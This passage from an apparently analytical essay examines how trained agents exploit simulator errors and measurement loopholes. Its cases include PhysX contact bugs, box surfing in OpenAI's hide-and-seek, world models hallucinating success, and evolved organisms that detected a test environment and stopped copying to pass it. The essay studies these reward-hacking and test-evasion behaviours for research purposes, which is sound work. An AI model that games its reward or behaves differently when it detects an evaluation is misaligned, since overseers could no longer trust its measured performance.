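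Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a single threshold in PhysX's collision code. To measure the distance between two shapes, the engine builds small triangles from points on them, and it treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area. That threshold is large enough to include pieces of a thin basket wall. The engine then calculated overlaps of typically 21.5 millimetres between objects that weren't touching. Correcting an overlap of that size within one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

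By the same arithmetic, halving the time step would double the speed, so in this case a shorter step could make the error worse. Using a much smaller threshold, as a later version of PhysX does, removed the false overlaps that the team had traced.

They also placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, without a robot, to see how different engines and settings removed an overlap.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out of place | Typical exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
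|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as RoboTwin uses it | 91% | 8.8 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default contacts | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 39 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 2.0 m/s | 11 ms |

The choice of setting mattered as much as the choice of engine. When the researchers limited the separation speed to 1 metre per second throughout each run, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%, because the limit changed the task as well as the error. Repairing the threshold worked better, with LingBot-VA succeeding in 98 of 100 new runs on five container tasks, up from 89. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

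Some researchers accept such errors to save computing time. *InterPrior*, a 2026 project that trains simulated people to handle objects, ran on Isaac Gym with the separation speed capped at 100, a limit far too high to restrain a can like RoboTwin's. To reduce overlaps, the project surrounds each object with a thin invisible margin, which takes much less computing time than a more accurate solver.

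### Exploitation in current simulators

The RoboTwin benchmark scored finished models and didn't select among them, so its error mostly ruined good placements and was not an exploit. LingBot-VA also succeeded in 19 container-task runs where the error occurred, often because a can that flew out of the basket could land back in it. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those runs with the ejection slowed down, 10 of them failed. A training process that rewarded such runs could have reinforced behavior that relied on the error.

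*Midas* (2022) provides direct evidence that training can exploit contact errors. It describes a simulator that never lets solid bodies intersect and compares it with Bullet on the task of putting an object into a container, using the same kind of reinforcement learning in both. In many of the successful Bullet runs, the object passed through the container's wall, and most of its recorded positions lay outside the region that a real object could reach. Policies trained in the intersection-free simulator stayed inside that region. They also earned more reward and succeeded more often after the same amount of training, so preventing intersections didn't make the task harder to learn.

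*IndustReal* (2023), a project on robot assembly, changed its training to discourage overlaps between simulated parts. After each simulated attempt to insert a peg, a program measured the deepest overlap. Training excluded attempts with an overlap of more than 1 millimetre and weighted the others according to depth. Of the versions the team tried, this one was best at both avoiding overlaps and learning the task.

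Publications from 2025 and 2026 describe precautions against physics exploits more often than they recount examples of them. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) lists two reward penalties whose stated purpose is to discourage the simulated humanoid from exploiting the simulator's physics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that policies can learn to exploit overlaps, false impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide. It adds that the time step, collision shapes and solver settings determine which of these errors a search can find.

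These precautions suggest that contact exploits are still possible but less surprising than they were. Sims and Cheney discovered them by watching their creatures, whereas a researcher who writes a penalty for them in advance already expects them. The precautions are far from universal, though. None of the 21 methods in Abuelsamen's survey that train a hand to turn an object in its grasp includes the depth of overlap in the reward. No paper in the survey reports how far a fingertip sinks into an object it is holding, so an exploit of this kind could easily go unnoticed until someone tried the policy on a real hand.

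## Hide-and-seek: what made box surfing and ramp launching possible

OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine in which the cheetah cartwheeled two years later. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six strategies that the two teams learned one after another. The first four would make sense in a room with real boxes, but the last two depend on how the simulated agents propel themselves.

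Each game set one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The arena held three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed fixed walls. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run off or rearrange the objects. After that, the hiders earned a point at every step when no seeker could see any of them, and lost a point when a seeker could. The seekers' points were the reverse. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The only other scoring rule was a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

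The agents were spheres with three kinds of action. An agent moved by applying a horizontal force to itself and turned by applying a twist. It could grab the nearest object in front of it, which kept the two attached until the agent let go. It could also lock an object in place, and then only its own team could unlock it.

### The six stages

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and drop inside. After only 10 million more games, the hiders countered by hauling the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

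Baker and his co-authors thought this would be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only useful tool. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to drag a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine.

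Box surfing therefore appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence, a gap nearly two and a half times as long as the first four stages combined. If OpenAI had stopped at 150 million games, it would have reported four strategies and no surfing. The findings depended on how long the researchers searched, as with the rare fault in the earlier example.

Surfing was reproducible. The published curves average three independent training runs, and all six stages appeared again when the researchers cut each team to a single agent, and when they also fixed the number and shape of the boxes. The hiders' defence, locking the boxes, was only partly effective, and their average reward kept falling even after they had learned it. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider, and the researchers think smaller teams often ran out of time.

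According to Quanta, none of the first four stages surprised the team. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson quotes Baker as saying that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise. So the designers foresaw the kinds of strategy that would work with real objects, and the simulator accounts for the two stages they did not foresee. Among the famous cases, this is some of the best evidence for the deflationary reading.

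### The physics of box surfing

Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's move action applies a force to its body whether or not it is on the ground. If a seeker does this while holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Let the seeker have mass m, the box mass M and the applied force size F. While they slide,

(m + M) × acceleration = F − friction from the floor.

The force F comes from the program, and no other object feels an equal push in the opposite direction. On a real crate, a rider has only the crate to push against. Their feet push the crate backwards exactly as hard as the crate pushes them forwards, and these two forces cancel when added over the pair. The equation becomes

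(m + M) × acceleration = horizontal force from the floor.

A steady push gets the rider nowhere, because the floor supplies just enough friction to hold the crate still.

Suppose a 70-kilogram rider stands on a 30-kilogram crate, and the friction coefficient between crate and floor is 0.4. Friction can resist up to 392 newtons (0.4 × 100 × 9.8). If the rider could apply 500 newtons to their own body without pushing against anything, the pair would accelerate at about 1.1 metres per second squared and cover nearly 5 metres in three seconds.

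In real physics, however, a person standing on a crate can still move it along by jerking their body. The rider leans back slowly, then swings forward up to a speed of, say, 1 metre per second. If the swing is gentle enough (below 5.6 metres per second squared with these figures), friction holds the crate in place, and the rider gains forward momentum by pushing against the floor through the crate. The rider then grips the crate and abruptly stops moving relative to it. Both start sliding forward at about 0.7 metres per second, and friction stops them roughly 6 centimetres further on. Covering 5 metres takes about 80 jerks.

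Box surfing as it appeared in the game fails the transfer test. A person can cross a real room on top of a box by swinging their upper body, but it is slow and tiring. A seeker moving at that pace probably wouldn't reach the fort before the game ended. OpenAI's agents couldn't have moved this way anyway, since a rigid sphere has no upper body to swing.

Box surfing was possible because the designers chose to move the agent by applying a force directly to its body, not because of a fault in MuJoCo. The engine correctly calculated the effect of that force, so surfing would still work with a shorter time step or a perfect treatment of contact. Applying the force directly also saved the designers from simulating legs or wheels, which were irrelevant to what they were studying.

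Other accounts blur this distinction. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that the seekers exploited a bug in the physics simulator. But they quote an explanation from OpenAI that attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way a move action becomes motion. OpenAI may have encouraged the confusion in 2019, when it tweeted that its agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics" (reproduced in The Sociable).

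In the paper, Baker and his co-authors are more careful. They write that agents were very skilled at exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and they list surfing separately from the exploitation of inaccurate physics. They also call these behaviours unwanted and say that future work should look for ways to build environments without them. But Baker called surfing exciting when he talked to Quanta, so even within one team it's hard to say whether the designers wanted it.

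The same choice would be accurate for a drone. Because a drone pushes against the air, a powerful enough one could land on a crate, grip it and drag it across the floor. If the spheres in the arena represented drones rather than people or wheeled robots, box surfing would pass the transfer test.

### Ramps and endless running

OpenAI admits in its post that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. It illustrates the surprises with four clips, one of which shows surfing. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes the other three. In one, hiders get rid of the ramps by exploiting the contact physics. In another, seekers run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. In the last, hiders pick up a box and run away with it endlessly.

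Dharna and colleagues add that the hiders removed a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle until it went through the wall. Benson gives a similar account. A real ramp would jam, so this is a true contact error, like those that threw Sims's creatures into the air.

OpenAI doesn't say exactly how the ramp got through the wall, but the way engines correct overlaps may explain it. If something keeps forcing a thin object into a wall, the object can end up more than halfway through, and the engine then pushes it out the far side because that is the shortest way out. The agents' method of propulsion may also have contributed, because it never let them slip. A real robot that pushed hard against a jammed ramp would soon lose its grip on the floor.

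The cause of the launches is less certain. Part of the effect is ordinary, because real ramps also turn forward speed into height. A body that reaches a ramp at 3 metres per second can rise at most v²/2g, or about 46 centimetres, if nothing adds energy. A seeker that keeps pushing as it climbs adds energy and can go higher. Any remaining energy must come from a contact error, most likely an overlap between the seeker, the ramp and the wall, which the engine corrects by throwing the seeker upwards. Without measurements of speed and height, nobody can tell how much of each launch came from such an error.

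A strong launch from a ramp would be an exploit, but using a ramp is not in itself one. In the third stage, seekers only had to get up a ramp and over a wall, which a wheeled robot with good tyres could also do. Being able to push themselves in mid-air may have helped them clear the wall.

Endless running, by contrast, needs no false physics. According to Dharna and colleagues, the floor in early versions of the game had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall panel and run backwards behind it, and the seekers never caught them. In Packt Hub's secondhand account, this happened only "in rare cases". OpenAI stopped it by adding walls and the penalty for leaving the play area.

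Dharna and colleagues admit that the endless running could have gone in their chapter on faulty rewards, but they put it under faulty environments because the fix changed both the reward and the environment. Under the transfer test, it is more clearly a measure loophole. A person with a head start and a light panel could do the same in any large field, so a better physics engine would not prevent it. The designers wanted a game of hiding in a confined space, but their program neither confined the players nor penalized them for leaving.

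The table sorts the behaviours by cause.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | Type of cause | With real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing, forts, ramp use, ramp defence | The rules of the game and the objects in the arena | No simulator error needed | Should work |
| Box surfing | Agents can push themselves without touching the ground | Modelling choice | Only by slow jerking |
| Locking every box against surfers | Surfing makes loose boxes dangerous | Response to a modelling choice | Works, but has less point |
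| Forcing ramps out of the arena | A ramp can pass through a wall | Contact error | Fails |
| Launching off ramps | Probably overlap between seeker, ramp and wall | Probably a contact error, in part | Lower jumps only |
| Running away with a box | No boundary and no penalty for leaving | Measure loophole | Works on open ground |

A more accurate engine could fix only the two ramp exploits. Removing surfing requires changing the agents themselves, and stopping the running requires changing the rules.

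### If agents needed something to push against

One way to test this explanation is to train the same agents again with the move action switched off whenever they aren't touching the floor. That would end surfing, but it would also strand seekers halfway up a ramp, so the third stage would disappear as well.

The more accurate repair is to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. A seeker could then no longer surf on a box, because the force on the seeker and the force on the box would cancel. A loose ramp would tend to slide backwards under a climbing seeker, but the seeker could lock the ramp first. The first four stages should still appear.

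Without the simulator error, the next stage would probably depend on team size. In one-on-one games, the seeker would have no obvious reply to locked ramps, and training might well end where the designers expected. With two or three seekers, one could stand on a box while a teammate on the floor dragged it to the fort, as people could with a real crate. Hiders would then have the same reason as before to lock every box. The last two stages, as OpenAI observed them, therefore depend on the error, although larger teams might reach something similar without it.

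Nobody seems to have published this experiment, and the known reruns of the game don't settle the question. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for training agents on more than ten thousand processor cores, used OpenAI's full environment. It lists four stages, ending with locking the ramps, and surfing is not among them. That may be only because the agents didn't train long enough, since OpenAI's agents stayed at the same stage for a long time.

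OpenAI and others have also used a simpler layout with a single room in one corner. OpenAI's agents went through only four stages there. The hiders dragged the only ramp into the room and blocked the doors with the only two boxes, which left the seekers with nothing to climb or ride. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports the same four stages in a version with just one box. These results show that the early strategies are easy to reproduce, but surfing had little chance to appear in this layout.

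In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly. They report that the agents ran, chased and built forts.

The most unusual rerun replaces trial and error with a model that has prior knowledge of the world. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model control of one hider and one seeker, which took turns. The agents saw only rendered images of the arena, acted by writing short Python programs, and kept notes to use in later games. Each round consisted of five games. Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, and seekers were climbing ramps by the tenth.

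That is about 50 games, compared with 100 million for ramp use in OpenAI's experiment. Chi and his co-authors warn against treating the ratio as a simple measure of efficiency, since their agents started with knowledge of what ramps and walls were for. The model may also have been trained on text about the original experiment. Still, the result fits the idea that anyone with ordinary knowledge of objects would try forts and ramps. The researchers do not describe any surfing, and 50 games would give the agents little chance of discovering it by accident.

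A proper test would also need a control group with the free push left in, because OpenAI's agents sometimes failed to surf for other reasons. In one setting without walls, they stopped after four stages even though they could still push themselves in mid-air. In other settings without walls, they stopped after two stages, and the hiders often ran off behind boxes. Agents that trained on smaller batches of data never reached ramp defence.

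Simulation time is no longer much of an obstacle. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game in a faster simulation framework that runs over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 91 billion steps in 380 million games would take about 13 hours, plus the time for learning. The new version has its own physics code, so its contact errors may differ from MuJoCo's.

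OpenAI ran one variant that is relevant to whether simulator bugs explain surprising strategies, although it didn't change how the agents propelled themselves. Two seekers tried to eat 50 food pellets scattered around the middle of a walled arena, and three hiders lost points for every pellet eaten. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as they could. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring up a box without blocking its teammates' way out.

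Baker and his co-authors call this strategy "completely surprising". It doesn't depend on a free push in mid-air or a ramp passing through a wall, and three people could do it to two others who had agreed to stand still. It also protected the food, which was the hiders' task, though without the fort the designers had imagined. The designers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that went too near the walls, but the hiders still trapped the seekers under every version. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

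## Simulators learned from data

Engineers build a learned simulator by training a neural network on recordings of a system in use, such as a robot arm or a video game, instead of writing the physics by hand. Given the current observation and an action, the network predicts the next observation and often the reward. Researchers call such a network a world model. When they feed each prediction back in as the next input, the network produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of events. An agent can train on rollouts without interacting with the real system.

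A hand-written engine applies its equations everywhere, including in situations its programmers never considered. A world model's predictions are most reliable in situations its recordings cover, and elsewhere they are guesses. Training pushes an agent into those other situations, because as the agent improves, it stops behaving like the one in the recordings. If a wrong guess favours the agent, training reinforces the actions that led to it, just as it reinforces actions that exploit a bug in a physics engine.

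### How small errors grow

Suppose a model misplaces a ball by an extra 0.1 millimetres at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After n steps, the error is

0.1 × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) millimetres.

A ball rolling into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so errors shrink and g is below 1. A tiny nudge can decide which side of a ridge a ball falls down, so errors grow and g is above 1.

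| Growth factor g | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 5.0 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm | 13.8 m |

In video models, the error per step can also rise, because the models take their own slightly wrong frames as input, and these differ from the real frames they trained on. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a video model's predictions with 200 recordings of a simulated robot arm. On a scale of visual difference where zero is a perfect match, the error was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. The error grew fairly slowly, but a nearly perfect picture can still show a gripper holding a cup that it has actually dropped.

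*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another while reality ranks them the other way round. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. Let ε be the size of misranking that a designer will tolerate. The model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than ε if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

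H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

With ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, and δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. In a state the recordings never covered, δ can approach 100%, which reduces the safe horizon to 2 steps.

The paper also proves that practically any imperfect model misranks some pair of policies, if the agent can vary its policy continuously. The misranking may be tiny, and the proof doesn't show that a search would find it. The result also applies to hand-written engines, since they are imperfect models too.

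### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The phrase "model exploitation" came into use after an experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The experiment used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

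The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable weights chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm tuned those weights for long survival in the predicted game, and the researchers put the controller into the real game only after this tuning.

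In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predicting network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The strategy doesn't transfer to the real game, where no movement puts out a fireball.

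To fix this, they made the imagined game more random. The second network assigns probabilities to possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
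| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost every imagined game to the end, then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to a fault other than the fireball trick. At that setting the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it couldn't learn to dodge. They don't say which of the two faults produced the high score at 0.50.

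A simplified calculation shows how the fireballs disappeared. Suppose the network gives a monster a 5% chance of firing at the next step, so the odds against it are 19 to 1. Sampling at temperature τ raises those odds to the power 1/τ. The odds against firing become 361 to 1 at a temperature of 0.50 and about 6 trillion to 1 at 0.10, but only about 13 to 1 at 1.15.

Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back, and it probably also makes the trick unreliable. Putting out a fireball depends on steering the network into a particular state, which random variation keeps disturbing. Dodging works under many variations, so it becomes the better strategy in the model as well as in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15 the imagined game was harder than the real one, and at 1.30 it was so hard that the agent learned less. To find the best temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber still needed scores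 from the real game, which the model was supposed to replace.

### False successes in video models

Many current world models generate video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a Minecraft agent called Dreamer 4 that trained inside one. Other groups use these models to train robot policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to movements. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the policy acts in the generated video, and a separate network classifies the frames as showing success or failure at the task.

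The policy can then earn rewards for hallucinated successes, in which the video shows the robot completing a task with movements that would actually fail. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, as their target system. The success rate inside the model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind.

Such a gap shows that training rewards have become unreliable, but it doesn't show how many of the rewarded rollouts were false. Most published figures instead measure how often a model predicts success for movements that researchers chose so that the robot would fail.

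*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful movements in six ways, such as loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. It gave 12 model configurations the same starting image with either the altered movements or a written description of them, and an automated judge checked whether the resulting video still showed success. The share of false successes ranged from 13% to 87%, with a median of about two-thirds. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised one 2-billion-parameter model's task completion from 14% to 92%, but also raised its false successes from 51% to 77%. Larger models weren't reliably better.

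Learned simulators can predict success even when the robot's actions would fail, probably because robot datasets consist mostly of successes. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes how the predictions of a model trained only on expert demonstrations collapse towards success. Such a model can learn that a video of a hand near a cup ends with the cup on a plate, largely regardless of what the hand does.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, checked outcomes by running the altered movements. On 484 verified failures in LIBERO, a published model gave the failed movements an average value of 0.601 and the corresponding successful ones 0.603. It rated 79% of the failures above 0.5, the threshold the researchers used for predicted success.

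They also tested a physical arm moving a cup. Before repair, an automatic comparison of images classified 13 of 15 predictions for failing movements as successes, but only 8 looked successful to at least two of three human raters. Automatic scores may therefore exaggerate the problem, though 8 in 15 is still a high rate.

Some false successes come from the model that judges success rather than the one that predicts the physics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that practised fitting a nut, using rewards from a model that interprets images. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. More accurate physics wouldn't have helped, so this was a measure loophole. When both the physics and the judge are neural networks, researchers have to check them separately to know which one the agent exploited.

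### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have less time to grow. Another remedy is to run the improved policy in the target system, record what happens, and retrain the model on those recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed repeating this cycle for difficult tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested both remedies. They started some rollouts from a real frame shortly before the point where the robot usually failed, so the model didn't have to generate the whole episode up to that point. Partway through training, they also collected 1,000 recordings of the improved policy. The table gives average success on two sets of LIBERO tasks.

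| Recordings used to train the world model | Some rollouts start near the hard part | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only imitates demonstrations) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the starting policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

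With the number of recordings held fixed, taking some from the improved policy added 5 points, and starting rollouts near the hard part added nearly 3. But the largest gain came from training in a world model at all. Even the version without retraining improved the policy by 26 points, despite its hallucinations. The complete method also raised average success on two real robot arms, from 51% to 80% on one and from 16% to 29% on the other.

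Other projects retrain their models in similar ways. *WMPO* (2025) tunes its video model on recordings of the policy itself, partly to capture failures more faithfully, and *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds attempts that almost succeed to the training data. *Rollback* (2026) found that retraining cut the average image error in predictions for a table-top curling task from 19.52 to 12.96, and the error fell in all 64 test episodes.

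However, failures made by altering successful demonstrations may be more informative data than the policy's own failures. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 fresh failures by a policy and another on 140 altered demonstrations. The second model separated successful from failing movements by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.014 for the first. The test also used altered demonstrations, which probably favoured the second model. With a longer version of this training, the share of false successes on the 484 LIBERO failures fell to between 30% and 43%.

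Uncertainty penalties work differently, by discouraging the agent from going where the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers train several networks on the same recordings. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement u is a rough warning of error. The agent then trains on

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λu,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried several strengths on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the agent earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between imagined and actual reward, but they also lowered the imagined reward. The penalty can't detect an error that all the networks share.

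*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each rollout is and gives unreliable ones less influence on the policy. It reports better results than earlier methods on LIBERO but acknowledges that its hand-designed warning signs may miss some kinds of hallucination.

### Newer simulators and the deflationary reading

Learned simulators support the idea that imperfect simulators lead to exploits. The fireball trick depended entirely on the model's errors, and the remedies above would have little purpose if policies didn't exploit such errors. But few of these exploits resemble the famous surprises. A robot policy that relies on a success the model wrongly predicted usually fails on a real arm, for example by dropping the cup, which is an ordinary reality gap.

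Learned simulators also give reason to doubt that simulator exploits will disappear as the technology advances. Sims could fix an energy leak by correcting the equation behind it, but a world model has no such equation, and retraining can change predictions that were already good. When Xu and colleagues reduced false successes in one set of LIBERO tasks, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful movements, up from 31%. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts after one version of the repair, down from 28.

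Newer simulators may be better in some respects. Hand-written engines often simulate cloth badly, but a video model can learn from recordings of real cloth. Folding a towel was one of the tasks at which Jiang and colleagues' real robots improved.

Learned simulators are harder to use for open-ended search than for training a robot to do one task, because a novelty reward works against the uncertainty penalty that keeps an agent close to the model's training data. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an agent for reaching situations in the real environment that the model predicts badly, so that the agent's experience could improve the model. Inside the model, the same reward would steer the agent towards hallucinations, with no real experience to correct them.

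## Sorting the recorded surprises by cause

Simulator errors produce surprising strategies in both hand-written and learned simulators. The deflationary reading is the stronger claim that these errors account for most of the celebrated cases. Two public collections are large enough to check this by counting: the anecdotes compiled by Lehman and colleagues, and the list of specification-gaming examples that Krakovna and colleagues maintain.

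### The evolution anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and received 90. They chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, for a "greatest hits" collection. They sorted these into four categories but did not say how many were in each. The counts below are a new tally of the story titles, which number only 27 because some cover several anecdotes.

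| Category | What it covers | Titles | Titles about exploits of faulty simulated physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The measure rewarded something the designers didn't want | 5 | 0, or 1 with the carbon case below |
| Unintended debugging | Evolved behaviour revealed an unknown bug | 6 | 3 |
| Exceeded expectations | A legitimate result went beyond what the designers expected | 8 | 0 |
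| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 | 0 |

Only half of the "debugging" titles are about exploits of simulated physics. Those titles cover the creatures of Sims and Cheney, Feldt's aircraft brakes and the wall-climbing robots in NERO. Two others are about faults in programs that don't simulate anything. One covers the Q\*bert bug, and the other covers a tic-tac-toe player that won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory.

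The sixth title covers two robot arms that worked around a handicap. In one experiment, the researchers had disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open, but the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the fingers apart. In the other, a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round. The bug led to a surprising movement but gave the arm no free energy, and a real arm with a broken motor might be able to move the same way.

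Of the 27 titles, 3 (11%) describe exploits of faulty simulated physics. That figure is a little unfair to the deflationary reading, because the collection includes evolved dance music and furniture, which nobody cites as a warning about unpredictable search. In the first two categories, where the results mostly thwarted the designers, the share is 3 of 11 titles (27%), or 4 of 11 (36%) with the carbon case. The deflationary reading also covers faults in ordinary software, so adding Q\*bert and tic-tac-toe brings the count to 5 or 6 of the 11, about half.

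Two of the biology stories also depend on quirks of the software. Some swimming creatures had a tiny, useless fin because the program's mutations could shrink a body part but never delete it. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, some organisms doubled the length of their genomes. The copying loop checked for the end of the genome only after every two copy instructions, so an organism with an odd number of instructions could run past the end and copy everything again.

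Lehman and colleagues judge from experience that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises people. The category has the fewest titles in their own collection, but that doesn't necessarily contradict their judgement. Editors who want the best stories have little reason to include many similar cases, such as creatures that grew tall and fell over.

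### Loopholes that real physics would reward

Simple arithmetic shows why Karl Sims's toppling creatures did so well on average speed over ten seconds. Suppose the program tracks the centre of mass. A rigid, uniform tower of height h that tips over without its foot slipping moves its centre of mass sideways by h/2, so its average speed is

(h/2)/10 = h/20 metres per second.

A 10-metre tower scores 0.5 metres per second by falling over without moving a joint, and a 20-metre tower scores twice that. Falling further only requires a taller body, which is simpler than getting several limbs to push in the right order to walk. Some creatures also somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

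The energy came from the starting position, since an upright tower of mass m and height h has mgh/2 of potential energy. Sims's remedy worked because the creatures used up that energy while they settled, before scoring began.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, ran into two loopholes in a row when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes tall towers that never moved. If the small jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a jump raises it to 14.5 centimetres. Any uniform tower taller than 29 centimetres scores higher without moving.

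Krcah then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. A motionless tower can't raise that block. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that they had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which lifted the foot high into the air.

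A real top-heavy pole would also tip over and swing its foot upwards, though nobody built one to see whether it could match the simulated scores. Krcah could have blocked both tricks by measuring how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting height. But then a creature that started folded up and straightened out might have scored well.

Sometimes the loophole is in how the researchers run the test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn within a single lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input, including the object itself. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by reversing whatever had happened last time. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order.

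Charles Ofria's case is closer to open-ended search, because his digital organisms had no target beyond surviving and copying themselves. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while but then rose.

Ofria's test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. No simulator error was involved, since the organisms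 were programs, not models of anything else.

Reinforcement learning has produced similar cases. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

They also describe agents in StarCraft II that earned rewards for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that regenerated, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator, so the same environment produced surprises of both kinds.

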